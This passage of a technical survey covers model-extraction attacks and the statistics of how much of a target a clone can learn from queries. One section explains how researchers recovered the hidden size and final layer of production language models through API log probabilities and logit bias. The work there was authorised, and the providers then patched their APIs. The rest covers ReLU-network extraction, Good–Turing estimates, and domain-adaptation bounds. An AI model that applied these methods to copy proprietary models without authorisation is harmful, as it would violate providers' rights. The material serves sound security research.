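Most of this work also depends on conditions that real services may not meet. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can send any input, and gets answers calculated to 64-bit precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that such attacks don't apply to the networks it studies, which are larger, have a different architecture and use 16-bit arithmetic. However, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement to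 know the architecture. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov regarded piecewise linear activation functions as the one essential assumption, but *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper by Asselineau and three co-authors on extracting networks with non-linear ones.

### The last layer of a language model

Large language models are much harder to extract in full. They take tokens as input, so an attacker can't make the tiny adjustments needed to find a kink. They also contain components that the attacks can't handle, are far larger than any network extracted so far, and return answers with limited precision. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives these reasons for attacking only the last layer, which has a simple structure.

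Before choosing the next token, the model represents the prompt as a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In LLaMA 7B, an openly available model, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each answer therefore contains 32,000 logits but can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, so a matrix of such answers has low rank.

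For example, suppose a model with four tokens and h = 2 produces the logits (1, 0, 2, 1) for one prompt and (0, 1, 1, 3) for another. Every other answer must be a linear combination of these two. If the logits for a third prompt begin with 2 and 3, that answer is twice the first answer plus three times the second, so the remaining logits must be 7 and 11.

To find h, the attacker sends many random prompts and counts how many answers are independent. For Pythia 1.4B, another open model, the count rose with each prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's true hidden size. Rounding errors keep later answers from being exact combinations of earlier ones, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the size of the independent components. This gave the hidden size to within one for five of six open models.

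The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768. The attack found 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions, and an attacker who sees only the outputs cannot count the other 11.

The same answers also reveal W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. For the six open models, the researchers confirmed that they had recovered W accurately after allowing for this matrix.

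Commercial services didn't return all the logits, but some had features that let an attacker reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could raise the logits of different tokens in different queries to bring each token into the set whose log probabilities were returned.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two of its models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the hidden size, for less than $200, and estimated that the full layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

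The last layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 7B, W has 131 million entries, about 2% of the model's parameters, and in LLaMA 65B the share is about 0.4%. Almost all the other parameters are used to turn a prompt into a hidden state, and the attacker learns nothing directly about that process. An attacker who already has some of the logits for a prompt can use W to compute the rest, but can't use it to predict the answer to a prompt that nobody has sent.

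### Units that no probe switches

Coverage limits attacks on ReLU networks too, because an attacker can recover a unit's weights from its kink only if some probe makes the unit switch. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks return zero on all but at most a p^−k fraction of the input space, and that an attacker may need p^k queries to find the nonzero region. With p = 10 and k = 6, that is a million queries, as with the door controller.

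Trained networks can have units that are almost as hard to reach. Ito and colleagues (2025) define a dead unit as one active on at most a fraction ε of random inputs, and a persistent unit as one inactive on at most a fraction ε. If ε is smaller than 1/N, an attacker who sends N random probes will probably never see the unit switch. For example, a unit that is active on one input in ten million has about a 90% chance of staying off for a million probes.

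They trained 20-layer networks, with 256 units in each hidden layer, on pictures of digits and clothes. On random noise, the lowest activation and inactivation probabilities in each layer fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends in the decision boundary and recorded which unit caused each one. The number of bends for a unit was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the unit is active. The formula gives the chance that the unit is active for one of two random inputs and inactive for the other. By this formula, a unit with p = 1/2 produces about 250,000 times as many bends as one with p = 1/1,000,000.

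Leaving out dead units does little harm to the clone, since they add nothing to the output on nearly all inputs. Persistent units are a bigger problem. If every input lies between −10 and 10, the unit max(0, x + 1000) is always active and returns x + 1000. It never produces a kink, but the next layer always receives its output. An attacker who leaves it out will get the weights of later units wrong, and the error may make the rest of the attack fail. Ito and colleagues therefore concluded that the 2025 attack doesn't always run in polynomial time.

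Earlier researchers had considered such units less important. Ito and colleagues report that the team behind the 2023 sign-recovery method found no persistent units in its network, and that the team behind the 2025 attack described them as rare. Chen and colleagues left out units that are always inactive because owners usually remove them before offering a model as a service, but that doesn't deal with persistent units, which a network may need. Depth probably explains part of the disagreement. When Ito and colleagues tested their sign-recovery method in 2026 on a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, they had to exclude only two of the 512 units in the last four layers.

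They handle persistent units with cross-layer extraction, inferring a unit's effect from kinks in the next layer, which are easier to find. The resulting clone gives the same answers as the target as long as the persistent units stay on and the dead units stay off. In their complete extraction from labels, they recovered every unit except those that were dead or almost dead.

The activation function may also affect how many units an attacker can reach. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative results by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so an inactive unit still passes on a weak signal. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered between 51 and 57 units with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. They had access to the target's gradients, hidden activations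 and parameters, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

Whether a unit counts as dead or persistent also depends on the inputs. A unit that almost never switches when the inputs are random noise may switch often when they are photographs, so an attacker with suitable photographs could find kinks that random probes miss.

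## What random probing misses in the long tail

An attacker often has no list of a table's entries, and so can't probe each one once. Someone copying a help-desk chatbot, for example, may have only a collection of typical customer questions, and can't tell in advance which of the company's records each question will bring up. Popular entries come up repeatedly, while many of the rare ones, which form the long tail, never do. Each rare entry matters little, but together they may receive a sizeable share of the traffic.

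The usual mathematical model treats the probes as independent draws from a fixed distribution that gives each entry its own probability p. The missing mass is the total probability of the entries that haven't been drawn yet. If the entries are unrelated and the probes come from the test distribution, traffic coverage is 100% minus the missing mass.

### The expected missing mass

One random probe misses an entry with probability 1 − p, so n probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The entry adds p to the missing mass if every probe misses it, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore p(1 − p)^n, and the expected missing mass is the sum of these contributions over all entries:

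Σ p(1 − p)^n.

In the ten-name directory, where the shares of calls range from 40% to 1%, ten well-chosen probes reveal everything, but ten random probes leave an average of 23% of the traffic uncovered. The most popular name contributes 0.2 points of this, because ten probes almost always hit it. The least popular contributes 0.9 points, because callers rarely ask for it. The largest contributions, 3.5 points each, come from the two names that each receive 10% of the calls.

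*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) derives a general bound on the expected missing mass, which is the average share of traffic that goes to entries no probe has hit. When n probes are drawn at random from the traffic distribution, an entry that receives a share p of traffic contributes p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass. This contribution is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), and even then it is less than 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. The expected missing mass of a table with N entries is therefore at most N/(e·n), whatever the frequencies. For 10,000 entries, about 368,000 random probes are enough to cover at least 99% of traffic on average.

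When n is smaller than N, this bound is weak, and Berend and Kontorovich prove a tighter one, e^(−n/N). They also show that the worst case for the attacker is a table of equally popular entries until n slightly exceeds N, and a table with one very popular entry and N − 1 equally rare ones for larger samples. With 10,000 entries and 100,000 probes, for example, the average missing mass is highest, at 3.7%, when one entry gets about 90% of the traffic and each of the others gets about one request in 100,000. This is almost exactly the earlier bound. If the number of entries has no limit, no such guarantee exists, and the missing mass can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

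### Ten thousand entries with Zipf frequencies

Real frequencies are usually far from equal. Zipf's law, which roughly describes how often words occur in a language, makes the i-th most common item 1/i times as frequent as the most common one. In a table of 10,000 entries that follows this law, the i-th entry has probability

p_i = 1/(9.7876 × i),

where 9.7876 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000. The most popular entry gets 10.2% of the traffic and the rarest gets about one request in 98,000. The less popular half of the table, 5,000 entries, gets 7% of the traffic in total.

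The missing-mass formula gives traffic coverage. For entry coverage, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) gives the expected number of distinct entries in the sample as Σ (1 − (1 − p)^n), the sum of each entry's chance of appearing at least once. The last column below shows coverage for a table of 10,000 equally popular entries, where entry coverage and traffic coverage are equal.

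| Random probes | Entry coverage (Zipf) | Traffic coverage (Zipf) | Chance of having seen the rarest entry (Zipf) | Coverage with equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 59% | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 82% | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 98% | 64% | over 99.99% |

With Zipf frequencies, the first thousand probes cover more than half of the traffic, even though nearly half of them are repeats. Progress then slows because the chance that the next probe reveals a new entry equals the current missing mass. After 10,000 probes, the attacker needs about five more to find a new entry. After 100,000, the attacker needs about 46 more, and about 1,440 entries are still unseen.

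The attacker needs about 68,000 probes for an even chance of seeing the rarest entry, because the chance of missing it in n probes, (1 − p)^n, falls to one half when n is about 0.693/p. A 95% chance requires about 293,000 probes.

### Collecting every entry

How many random probes it takes to see every entry at least once is known as the coupon collector's problem, after promotions in which customers try to collect a full set of coupons from cereal boxes. With N equally popular entries, of which k are still missing, each probe finds a missing one with probability k/N, so finding the next takes N/k probes on average. Adding these waits from k = N down to k = 1 gives

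N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

Recovering every entry in a 10,000-entry table takes about 97,900 uniformly random probes on average, nearly ten times the size of the table. Finding the last missing entry alone takes 10,000 probes on average.

With Zipf frequencies, an attacker needs the same 97,900 probes on average to hit the rarest entry, and about 740,000 to complete the table. Zipf frequencies therefore make it faster to cover most of the traffic but slower to recover the whole table. *Uniform versus Zipf distribution in a mixing collection process* (Doumas and Papanicolaou, 2019) studies large collections that mix equally common coupons with Zipf-distributed ones. In its approximation for the average number of draws, the equally common coupons affect only the leading factor, at least up to the sixth term.

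### Estimating the missing mass from single sightings

The calculations so far require every entry's frequency, which an attacker normally doesn't know. But the attacker can estimate the missing mass from the sample, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. According to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Turing never published the theory but allowed Good to do so.

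The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of entries seen exactly once, divided by the number of probes. Suppose 20 random calls to a directory produce these results:

| Name | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Adler | 6 |
| Brandt | 4 |
| Costa | 3 |
| Dietz | 2 |
| Five other names | 1 each |

Five names have come up only once, so the estimated missing mass is 5/20 = 25% and the estimated traffic coverage is 75%. An attacker can count documents, or passages that a language model has memorised, in the same way.

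This works because each of the 20 probes can be treated as a new probe sent after the other 19. Its name would be new only if it appears once in the whole sample, which is true of five of the 20 probes. A fresh probe should therefore find a new name about a quarter of the time. This reasoning gives the missing mass after 19 probes instead of 20, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

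In the Zipf example, about 1,840 of the 2,810 entries revealed by 10,000 probes appear just once. Dividing 1,840 by the 10,000 probes gives an estimate of 18%, which matches the true missing mass. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the method by simulation on two other distributions, one with equal frequencies and one in which each entry is 5% less common than the one before. Averaged over 100 trials, the estimates were close to the true missing mass in both cases.

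In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) showed that, for a large number of probes n, the estimate's worst-case mean squared error over all possible frequencies is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 10,000 probes, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. They also proved that no other method can guarantee a mean squared error below 0.25/n, or a typical error below about 0.5 points, so there is little room for improvement.

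An attacker may care about only part of the target, such as the sales department. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that the unseen part of any group fixed in advance can be estimated with the same accuracy, with a bound that falls as 1/n. If two of the five names seen once belong to sales staff, the attacker can estimate that 2/20 = 10% of calls go to sales staff who haven't come up yet.

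### The rule of three

If a particular event, such as the target mentioning a certain person, hasn't occurred in n independent probes, the attacker can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below 3/n. This limit, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.996/n. After 10,000 probes without the event, the limit is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in clinical trials. If none of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, the drug could still cause it in up to one patient in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can lead people to overestimate how often an unobserved side effect occurs, because 3/n is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

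The limit applies to a single event chosen without looking at the results, not to all unseen events combined. After 100,000 probes of the Zipf table, the limit for each unseen entry is 0.003% of the traffic, but the unseen entries together receive about 2.2%, more than 700 times as much. An attacker who wants to know their combined share needs the Good–Turing estimate.

Failing to find something is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist when the attacker has examined nearly everything. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a burglary survey. If the survey covers 99% of a city's residents and none report a burglary, the city probably has few or none, but the same result from 10% of residents leaves much more doubt. An attacker who sends random probes to an unknown list can't tell how much is left to examine.

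### When the missing mass is very small

An error of 0.8 percentage points hardly matters if the missing mass is 18%, but it makes the estimate useless if the missing mass is 0.01%. An attacker looking for rare behaviour wants a small relative error, such as an estimate within 10% of the true missing mass, however small that is. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can achieve this for every distribution, even with unlimited probes.

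The proof uses targets whose entries quickly become rare. The first entry gets half the traffic, the next two share a quarter, the next two share an eighth, and so on. In each pair, one entry gets three times as much traffic as the other, but the attacker doesn't know which.

One such pair, X and Y, receives four units of traffic, split three to one, and all the later pairs combined also receive four. Suppose the attacker has seen X and every entry in the earlier pairs, but not Y or anything after it. If Y is the more popular of the two, the missing mass is 3 + 4 = 7 units. If X is, the missing mass is 1 + 4 = 5 units. The same sample can come from either target, so any estimate will be wrong by at least a sixth of the true value for one of them.

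Samples like this are uncommon, but a larger budget doesn't eliminate them. As n grows, the same ambiguity arises with a pair further down the tail. Mossel and Ohannessian show that for a suitable sequence of increasing sample sizes, the probability of such a sample stays above a fixed positive number. For any estimation method, they can construct a single target on which that method keeps failing.

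The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate in relative terms when the tail is heavy enough, as with power-law frequencies (where an entry's frequency is proportional to a fixed power of its rank). It is enough that the expected number of entries seen exactly once keeps growing as the sample grows. If thousands of entries have appeared once, chance changes that count by only a few percent, but if only one or two have, the estimate can easily double or fall to zero. Any finite table eventually reaches this second stage. After a million probes of the Zipf table, the expected number of entries seen exactly once is about 0.3, so the estimate will usually be zero.

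Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, showed that an attacker can't work out how many probes are enough just from knowing that the tail is heavy. For each distribution with a tail close to a power law, the relative error eventually becomes small as the sample grows, but at any given sample size some of these distributions still defeat every estimator. Guaranteeing a small relative error requires a stronger assumption about the shape of the tail.

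Knowing the target's structure can solve the problem here too. If the attacker knows that each entry is less popular than the previous one by the same unknown factor, they can estimate that factor from the common entries and use it to calculate the frequencies of the rare ones. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that this method gives an accurate relative estimate, even though the tail is light.

### Predicting how many entries are still to come

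Missing mass is the share of traffic that goes to unseen entries, so it doesn't show how many entries are unseen. An unseen 0.1% might consist of ten entries or ten million. In *Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization*, Lladser, Gouet and Reeder (2011) noted that a small part of a microbial environment may contain a vast number of species, so they recommended predicting the share of the environment that belongs to unseen species instead of trying to count all the species. Likewise, an attacker who doesn't know a table's size can estimate traffic coverage much more reliably than entry coverage.

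An easier question is how many new entries a given number of further probes will reveal. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher a version of it after spending two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. He wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, describe the solution that Good and Toulmin later gave, which is to add and subtract these counts in turn:

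118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

The formula works well for periods up to the length of the original one. For a period t times as long, it multiplies the number of species seen i times by t^i, which grows very quickly with i when t is more than 1. For four more years (t = 2), it predicts 8,388 new species from Corbet's table, which lists only 435 species and stops at those caught 15 times. Leaving out the six species caught 15 times would change the prediction to −188,220.

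Orlitsky and colleagues stabilized the formula by cutting off the sum at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, so that the large positive and negative terms mostly cancel. With this change, n probes are enough to predict the number of new entries in a further sample up to about log n times as large, whatever the frequencies, with an error that is small relative to the number of further probes. They also proved that no method that works for every distribution can raise this limit by more than a constant factor. Because the multiple grows only logarithmically, an attacker who increases the sample from a thousand probes to a million only doubles it.

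Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, developed a method with much better worst-case guarantees than earlier ones for predictions between doubling the sample and the logarithmic limit. Predictions beyond that limit require an assumption about the tail, usually that it follows a power law. Under that assumption, Eriksson estimates that if the sample contains S distinct entries, a fraction α of which appeared once, then r times as many further probes should reveal about S × ((1 + r)^α − 1) new ones.

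In the Zipf table after 10,000 probes, S is about 2,810 and α is about 0.65. The formula predicts roughly 9,900 new entries from another 90,000 probes, but only about 7,190 remain to be found, and the true average is about 5,750. The prediction fails because a true power law never runs out of entries, while this table stops at 10,000. The attacker could not have seen this clearly from the first 10,000 probes, since entries near the end of the table had hardly begun to appear.

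### Dependent probes and different users

All of these estimates assume that probes are independent. Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unrealistic, for instance because each word in a sentence depends on the words before it. An attacker who asks follow-up questions about each new entry also breaks the assumption, so the number of entries seen once no longer gives a reliable estimate.

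A probe may also reveal several related entries at once, as when one search returns a whole department. Eriksson shows that Good and Toulmin's formula still works for such groups if their size is limited and the groups are independent. Without a size limit, prediction can become impossible. If all the animals in a region live in one cave, an expedition finds either every species or none, and one that misses the cave cannot tell how many species are inside.

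A large sample also can't correct for probes from the wrong distribution. *NOVA* (2026), which analyses AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, points out that the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the current generator's next draw will be new to the current batch. That differs from the chance of finding something valid that is missing from everything collected so far. An attacker who switches to a new source of questions therefore can't reuse the old estimate, and an estimate from the new batch alone ignores entries the attacker already had.

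The target's real users may also request different entries from those the attacker probes. Suppose an attacker sends 100,000 random probes with Zipf frequencies. If users' requests follow the same distribution, the clone covers 98% of them, though its accuracy also depends on its guesses for the rest. If users instead request all 10,000 entries equally often, the same clone covers only 86%. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is about 2% in both cases, because the attacker calculates it from the probes alone.

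## How coverage limits the accuracy of a clone

After 10,000 random probes of the Zipf table, an attacker can repeat the target's answer to about 82% of ordinary requests and has to guess the rest. The clone's accuracy on any test distribution is an average over these two kinds of input:

accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)·g.

Here c is the traffic coverage, a is the clone's accuracy on covered inputs, and g is its accuracy on all other inputs. Accuracy means agreement with the target, so the formula gives the clone's fidelity.

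If the target is a perfect oracle and the attacker stores every answer, the clone's accuracy on covered inputs, a, reaches its maximum of 1. The clone's overall accuracy can therefore be at most c + (1 − c)·g, where c is the share of inputs covered and g is the clone's accuracy on the rest.

Coverage alone doesn't set a ceiling, because g can be anything from 0 to 1. For the table filled by rolling a ten-sided die, g is 0.1 on average. For the delivery firm's price list, g is 1 once the attacker has probed two parcels. (If c also includes the prices that follow from those two answers, then c itself is 1. The accuracy is 100% either way.)

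For the Zipf table with ten equally likely answers, the more exact coverage figures are 81.6% of traffic and 28.1% of entries. The clone's expected accuracy is 0.816 + 0.184 × 0.1 = 83% on ordinary traffic, but the same clone's is 0.281 + 0.719 × 0.1 = 35% if every entry counts equally.

The gap between the two scores shrinks if the attacker can do better than chance on unprobed entries.

| Accuracy on unprobed entries (g) | Ordinary traffic | All entries equally |
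|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 35% |
| 50% | 91% | 64% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An experimenter who knows the coverage can also calculate g from the clone's accuracy. If the clone scored 95% on ordinary traffic, g would be (0.95 − 0.816)/0.184 = 73%. That is far above chance, so either the entries are related or the attacker knew something about them beforehand.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

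The no-free-lunch theorem shows that g equals chance for every learning method if every possible target is equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds. The other two could both be tasty, both not, or only one or the other tasty, which makes four cases. Whatever the learner predicts for these two kinds, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the remaining case, so its average accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

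With r possible answers instead of two, the average is 1/r. The score includes only inputs outside the sample, so the theorem applies to g but not to c or a.

The result depends on giving all possible targets equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since no answer then carries information about any other. Wolpert, who proved the first of the theorems, also denies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they are a reason to make this assumption. He uses it to show that a method's success on unseen inputs depends on how well the method matches the targets it actually encounters.

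The objection that real targets aren't uniformly distributed doesn't show which method suits them. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several methods on held-back data and picks the best. Averaged over all possible targets, picking the worst would do equally well on unseen inputs. An attacker who keeps the clone with the best score on held-back probes therefore assumes that success on those inputs carries over to others. The probes can't prove this assumption, though few people would dispute it.

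The theorem also has a worst-case version, in which every learning method fails on some distribution of inputs and answers. In *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, Hirata (2025) published a proof of this version that a computer can check.

The proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses the same reasoning as the accuracy formula. If a learner has seen at most half of a set of equally common inputs, and the yes-or-no answers are random, its expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Since this is an average over all targets, the error must be at least that high for some target. But that target may differ for each method, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular system is hard to copy.

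### Subgroups seen once or never

Exact coverage means little for a photograph classifier, because users hardly ever send the same photograph twice. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats the inputs as a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and against different backgrounds. In his model, all members of a subgroup have the same label, and a learner that gets one member right will probably get the others right too, an effect he calls coupling. If coupling holds, one probe can cover a whole subgroup.

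Feldman proves a version of the accuracy formula for this setting. The learner's error is the sum of its mistakes on subgroups it has seen and subgroups it hasn't, with each subgroup weighted by its expected frequency. The best possible learner reproduces every label it has seen and picks the most likely label everywhere else.

In one of Feldman's examples, 50,000 subgroups have Zipf frequencies, and the learner gets 50,000 training examples from ten equally common classes. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, so about 17% of new inputs come from subgroups the learner has never seen, by the Good–Turing estimate. If the learner gets a tenth of these right by chance, its error is 15%, which is Feldman's figure for the best possible learner.

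A learner that also fails to fit the subgroups it has seen only once loses about seven more percentage points. It can't safely ignore an example that appears once, because it can't distinguish an outlier that will never come up again from a member of a moderately rare subgroup.

Feldman uses another mixture, with 500 subgroups that each receive one request in a thousand and 500,000 that each receive one in a million. An attacker who sends 1,000 probes will see about 184 of the more common subgroups exactly once, along with about 500 of the rarer ones. If the answers are random yes-or-no labels, an attacker who keeps every answer has an expected accuracy of 66%, while one who discards all 684 single sightings has 57%. Nearly all of that loss comes from discarding the 184 more common subgroups, but the attacker can't tell from the sample which ones they are.

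A clone that is a stored table keeps these answers, but a trained clone may not, especially if the training method discourages memorisation, and then a falls below 1. Differentially private training, for example, limits how much any single example can affect a model. In an experiment Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. Private training also adds noise, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

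More direct evidence comes from Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who found that removing memorised examples from the training data made models significantly less accurate. They also found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking training and test images where removing the training image made the model much worse at classifying the test image.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind apply to typical datasets. Real subgroups may also share features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare features memorised from different examples. A clone that has seen a rare breed of dog and, separately, a rare kind of hat may recognise the dog wearing the hat. This would raise g above chance on combinations no probe has covered.

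### Guarantees when test inputs come from elsewhere

An attacker often draws probes from one distribution and wants a clone that works on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a well-known limit on the error in this situation. Applied to extraction, it covers targets that answer yes or no, and clones from a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every clone in the class satisfies

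test error ≤ probe-distribution error + ½·D + 4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

The terms have these meanings:

- The probe-distribution error is how often the clone disagrees with the target on fresh inputs from the distribution that produced the probes. It isn't the error on the probes themselves, which is zero for any clone that stores all the answers.
- ½·D measures how much the two distributions differ from the point of view of this class of clones. For any two clones in the class, compare how often they disagree on probe inputs with how often they disagree on test inputs. ½·D is the largest such difference that appears in samples of m inputs from each distribution.
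- The square root allows for chance differences between those samples and the full distributions. The number v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.
- λ is the lowest combined error that any single clone in the class can achieve, adding its error on the probe distribution to its error on the test distribution.

Estimating D uses none of the query budget, because it requires inputs but no answers from the target. Ben-David and colleagues estimate this kind of difference by training a classifier to distinguish one set of inputs from the other. The attacker can't measure λ this way, because λ depends on the target's answers to test inputs.

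The sampling term can be large. For linear classifiers with nine features, v is 10, and with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the term adds 57 percentage points to the limit. With a million inputs from each, it still adds seven.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows why both D and λ matter. In a simplified version of one of its examples, the target answers "yes" to even numbers and "no" to odd numbers from 0 to 11. The attacker probes only odd numbers, but users send only even ones. The attacker can choose only clones that answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" from there upwards. All six probes return "no", so a clone that always answers "no" fits all six but is wrong on every number users send.

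The limit allows for this. Two threshold clones disagree on an unbroken run of numbers, in which the counts of even and odd numbers differ by at most one. Each number makes up a sixth of its distribution, so ½·D is 1/6. The best joint clone answers "yes" only to 0, which leaves five of the six even numbers wrong, so λ is 5/6. Without the sampling term, the limit is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 100%. As the list of numbers gets longer, D approaches zero, but the clone still fails.

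Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that without answers to any test inputs, no learning method can guarantee success, even if the target follows the same rule on both distributions and D is small. The same is true if λ is small instead of D. An extraction attacker has an advantage over the learner in their model because the attacker can send some of the users' inputs as probes. In the example, probing a single even number would show that the clone is wrong.

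These limits guarantee a minimum accuracy for the clone but don't cap it, so a weak guarantee doesn't mean that the clone is poor. For example, if the attacker probes two light parcels and the firm's customers send only heavy ones, the clone gets every price right even though the two distributions don't overlap.

The Zipf clone's expected error is about 17% on ordinary traffic and 65% when every entry counts equally. A simpler limit from the earlier study by Ben-David and colleagues replaces D with the variation divergence, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. For these two distributions it is 1.33, so the limit on the error is 150%, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 100%. Lecture slides by Tian (2024) use the total variation distance, which is half as large. Adding this distance to the clone's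 error on ordinary traffic gives a limit of 83%, which is valid but well above the actual 65%.

### Density-ratio coverage

Another way to compare two distributions is to divide each input's probability in the test by its probability of being the next probe. The largest of these ratios, w, measures density-ratio coverage, and a smaller w means better coverage. Since no mistake counts more than w times as much in the test as it does under the probe distribution,

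test error ≤ w × probe-distribution error.

In the Zipf table, the rarest entry receives about one random probe in 98,000. If users request all 10,000 entries equally often, that entry's share of requests is 9.8 times its share of probes, the highest ratio in the table. After 100,000 probes, the clone is wrong on about 2% of ordinary traffic, so the upper limit on its error with equal requests is 19%, and the actual error is 13%. After 10,000 probes, the upper limit is above 100%, so it is useless.

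If the test includes an input that the attacker's method of choosing probes can never produce, w is infinite because its calculation divides by zero. To avoid this, every input that can occur in the test must also be a possible probe. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that researchers often add this condition to the assumption that the target follows the same rule on both distributions. An attacker who sends only English questions to a multilingual chatbot violates the condition if any user writes in French.

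An infinite ratio removes the guarantee on the clone's accuracy but doesn't set a ceiling on it. The guarantee disappears whether French questions make up 0.1% of the traffic or 90%, and the clone might still answer them all correctly by translating what it learned in English. A ceiling requires an assumption about g. Suppose 10% of requests concern entries that no probe can reach, and each entry has ten equally likely answers that are independent of the rest. Then the expected accuracy can't exceed 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%, however large the budget.

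Making the ratio finite may not help much in practice. Suppose one probe in a million in the example above is a random even number, while users still send only even numbers. The ratio is then a million, and an attacker with 10,000 probes has a 1% chance of sending any even numbers.

The attacker could also give more weight to the stored answers for inputs that resemble the test distribution. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues found that this weighting can greatly reduce the error on one task and greatly increase it on another, even when the attacker's data look the same in both.

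### A guarantee for wide neural networks

In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used neural tangent kernel theory to derive an upper bound, specific to model extraction, on how often a clone and its target disagree. In this theory, a very wide neural network changes so little during training that a linear approximation around its starting weights describes it well. The kernel is a matrix, Θ, that measures how similarly the network treats each pair of inputs.

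For N probes and K classes, the limit on disagreement is the sum of three terms:

1. the share of probes on which the clone's score for the target's label beats its next-highest score by no more than a chosen margin γ, or doesn't beat it at all
2. 4K·R·√(trace of Θ)/(γN), where R measures how much training changed the target's outputs, relative to Θ
3. an allowance for chance that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N

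A larger margin γ increases the first term and decreases the second. The clone's error against the true labels is at most its disagreement with the target plus the target's own error.

The guarantee assumes an attacker who knows the target's architecture, starting weights and training inputs, sees full probabilities, and has no query limit. It also assumes the test inputs come from the same distribution as the probes, so it doesn't cover uniform or deliberately rare inputs. Because it is an upper limit on disagreement, it doesn't limit how faithful a clone can be.

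Zhang and colleagues consider the limit impractical to calculate directly. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, computing the full kernel matrix would take more than 1,000 GPU hours. Instead, they estimate R from a few hundred images and combine it with the target's accuracy to predict which of two models is easier to copy. The predictions were right for 89.6% of pairs.

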